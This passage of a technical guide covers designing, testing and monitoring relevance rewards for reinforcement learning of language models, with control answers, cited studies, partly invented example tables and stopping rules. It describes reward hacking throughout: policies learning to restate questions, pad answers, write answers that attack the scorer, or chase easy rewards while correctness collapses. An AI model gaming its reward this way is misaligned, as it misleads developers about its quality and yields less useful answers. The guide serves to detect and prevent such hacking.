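| Model trained on marked errors | 2,800 labeled answers, or about $4,600, in Wu and colleagues' study | Background information |
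| Sentence-level reward model | Preference labels and a program to split the text | Learns what people prefer, which may not be relevance |
| Rubric with an LLM judge | A rubric per question and a large-model call per answer | Credits vague matches and rewards additions |

A reasonable default is an LLM judge given the narrative, plus a rubric for open-ended questions. A similarity score takes little compute and can first filter out answers that are plainly off the subject.

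### Score control answers

Control answers are answers whose correct ranking the developer already knows. The developer compares each one with a good answer to the same question, here B, "Yes, goldfish do grow."

| Control answer | Example | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Restated question | "Many people wonder: do goldfish grow?" | Well below B |
| Answer to another question | "The capital is Lima." | Below the pass mark |
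| Correct answer in other words | "Yes, these pets get bigger with age." | About the same as B |
| Negated answer | "No, goldfish do not grow." | Below B on the full reward |
| Padded answer | B, then three sentences about railways | Below B |

A topicality-only score should rate the negated answer about the same as B, but the full reward has to distinguish them, so the developer should test both scores. Scoring the answer to another question is the simplest form of the swapped-question test.

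A language model can write most of the controls, and a person should check them. But the model's writing style can affect the scores. To compare long and short answers, Lu and colleagues had a model lengthen an answer and then shorten the lengthened version. Because the model had written both versions, its style was less likely to explain any difference in their scores.

Accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't reveal these weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a scorer for questions about images on 1,000 deliberately bad answers, 250 of each of four kinds. The scorer used a language model to extract the policy's answer and a program to check it. The table compares the normal setup with one in which the language model could see the correct answer.

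| Test | Correct answer hidden | Correct answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary answers | 95.0% | 94.6% |
| False credit: irrelevant answer | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| False credit: plausible but wrong | 5.6% | 7.5% |
| False credit: no final answer | 11.5% | 15.7% |
| False credit: written to attack the scorer | 18.0% | 22.4% |

Accuracy was almost the same in both setups, but false credit was higher for every kind of bad answer when the model was given the correct one. The model may have copied the correct answer instead of using what the policy wrote. Irrelevant answers were the easiest to catch, so a developer who tests only those will underestimate false credit.

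### What a 3% error rate does in training

Suppose a pass mark wrongly accepts 6 of 200 answers that both assessors called off topic. The observed error rate is 3%, but because the sample is small, the 95% upper bound is about 6.4%. If the pass mark had accepted none of 300 such answers, the upper bound would still be about 1.2%.

An error rate of 3% on off-topic answers does little harm in an evaluation. If 10% of a system's answers are off topic, these errors raise its pass rate by 0.3 percentage points, which is rarely enough to change how systems rank.

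In training, the policy might write 16 answers to each question. If each one independently had a 3% chance of being off topic and accepted, the share of groups with at least one such answer would be

1 − 0.97^16 = 39%.

If 6.4% of off-topic answers were accepted, which is the upper bound, 65% of groups would contain at least one accepted off-topic answer. These figures assume that nearly every attempt at the question is off topic. If only 10% of attempts are off topic and 3% of those are accepted, each answer has a 0.3% chance of being both off topic and accepted, and 4.7% of groups contain at least one such answer. With 64 questions per training step, that is still about three groups per step.

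A false acceptance matters most when the policy has produced no good answers. Suppose 15 answers get 0 and the wrongly accepted one gets 1. GRPO scales rewards within the group, which gives the accepted answer an advantage of 3.9. In a group where half the answers pass, each passing answer gets an advantage of only 1, so GRPO reinforces the mistake almost four times as strongly.

The errors are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose all six accepted answers opened by repeating the question, and only ten of the 200 had that opening. The scorer then accepts 60% of the off-topic answers that open this way and none of the others. If the policy learns to open this way, the error rate for its off-topic answers will rise from 3% toward 60%. The developer should therefore read the six answers and look for a shared cause, which the average rate does not show.

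### Choose how relevance enters the reward

A developer can add relevance to the other scores, multiply them by it, cap it, or require it to reach a pass mark. The next table uses invented scores on a scale from 0 to 1, with the cap and the pass mark both set at 0.7. The capped version divides relevance by 0.7, limits the result to 1, and multiplies it by quality.

| Answer | Relevance | Quality | Added | Multiplied | Capped | Pass mark |
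|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, correct and short | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B, with the question's words repeated | 0.95 | 0.55 | 1.50 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| A, restated question | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Polished answer to another question | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0 |

Adding and multiplying both favor the version of B that repeats the question's words, because extra relevance keeps earning reward. The cap and the pass mark rank the plain version first.

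Adding relevance to the reward can still help a lot. Chen and colleagues first rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model only for the share of its claims that a search-based checker could confirm. That share rose from 45% to 70%, but GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment identified him as an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law. The researchers then added 0.1 to the reward whenever an LLM judge preferred the new answer to one from the original model. The win rate rose to 54.4%, and 68% of claims were still confirmed.

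Like Kim and Seo's reward, this one adds its parts together, so a policy can make up for lost relevance by scoring higher on another part. Chen and colleagues also tried a bonus for detail, worth 0.1 × log(1 + number of confirmed facts). Going from 30 confirmed facts to 83 earns another 0.1, as much as winning the relevance comparison. With that bonus, the win rate fell to 45.7%. The study had no human evaluation, and checking facts during training took 32 high-end processors.

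A model can also learn to pursue easy rewards at the expense of difficult ones. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that when a model earned reward for both correct and short answers, nearly all its answers became short while correctness collapsed. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by shifting weight during training toward the rewards that lag behind. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, instead recommends multiplying the rewards, so that extras earn nothing when the answer is wrong.

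But a strict condition can also do harm. *From Refuse to Richness* compares rewards for having no unsupported sentence (support), for covering the rubric (coverage), and for a weighted sum of support, coverage and winning a quality comparison. These are the results for a 4-billion-parameter model:

| Reward | Answers fully supported | Rubric coverage | Win rate in creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
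| None (untrained) | 21% | 0.46 | 21% |
| Support only | 41% | 0.33 | 11% |
| Coverage only | 10% | 0.55 | 38% |
| Weighted sum | 27% | 0.50 | 29% |

The model trained only on support learned to give less information. Wang and colleagues conclude that a soft sum works better than an all-or-nothing condition. That makes sense for full support, because only a fifth of the untrained model's answers had it and the rest would get no reward. An all-or-nothing condition is better suited to topicality, because most attempts at an ordinary question are already on topic.

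A sharp quality cutoff can make training unstable. With continuous quality scores, *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) found that giving a brevity bonus only above a threshold worked worse than multiplying the bonus by the quality score, and made answers too short. The two methods are equivalent when quality scores are only 0 or 1.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, offer a smoother cap. They subtract a reference value from each reward, convert the result to a probability and take its logarithm. Raising a score from 2 below the reference to the reference adds 1.43 to the transformed reward, but raising it from 2 above to 4 above adds only 0.11. The policy therefore gets more reward for improving its weakest quality than its strongest.

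The capped version is probably the best starting point for rewarding relevance, because it also gives partial credit to near misses. Correctness needs a separate check, and padding needs a separate penalty.

### Run a small optimization

The trial that takes the least compute involves no training. The policy writes 64 answers to each test question, and the developer picks the highest-scoring answer from the first 4, the first 16 and all 64. If people rate the answers picked from all 64 as less useful than those picked from the first 4, the reward is already failing.

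A short training run tests the reward harder. The developer should use a small β, so that the policy drifts far enough to expose problems, and save several versions along the way. People who didn't label the training data then rate each version's answers for usefulness, without knowing which version wrote them. The results might look like this invented example:

| Drift from the starting model | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
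|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Usefulness, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

The reward rises throughout, while usefulness peaks at a drift of 5. The difference between two versions' ratings on the same question has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so the average difference over 100 questions has a margin of error of about 0.24. The fall from 3.6 to 3.4 could therefore be chance, but the fall to 3.1 probably isn't.

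Automatic checks can fill the gaps between human ratings. *Rubric Dropout* graded new answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and tracked the share of criteria that the training judge accepted and the stronger one rejected. A rising share is an early warning, but this check can miss a bias toward long answers if both judges share it.

A developer can also test the warning system. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge known biases so that they could see when a policy began to exploit them. If a developer makes the judge prefer answers that restate the question and the warning system misses this, it will probably miss accidental biases too.

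### Set a stopping rule and renew the labels

The developer should choose the stopping rule before the main run, so that a rising reward can't influence the choice. In the invented example, the rule could be to stop when usefulness falls more than 0.24 below its best value and return to the best version. Training would then stop at a drift of 20 and return to the version at a drift of 5. The rule should also stop the run if the scorer starts accepting more off-topic controls or if answers exceed a set length.

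The training reward can't be used to decide when to stop training. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the reward was highest at or near the end. But with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, performance on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no outside judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write ten answers, and measure how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric. It was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the checkers' rubric scores.

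However, this signal misses anything the rubric leaves out. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, so a developer relying on the signal would have continued. But on medical questions, the checkers preferred the untrained policy when they judged without the rubric. Human usefulness ratings should therefore take precedence when they conflict with the signal.

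Labels also go out of date, because they describe the starting model's answers and the policy's answers change during training. After each run, the developer should label new answers, add examples of any trick the policy learned to the control answers, and repeat the tests. The developer should also collect new labels and repeat the tests after changing the judge or the embedding model. Most of the new labels should go to the highest-scoring answers, since training will reinforce mistakes there first, but some should go to a random sample to give unbiased estimates of the error rates.
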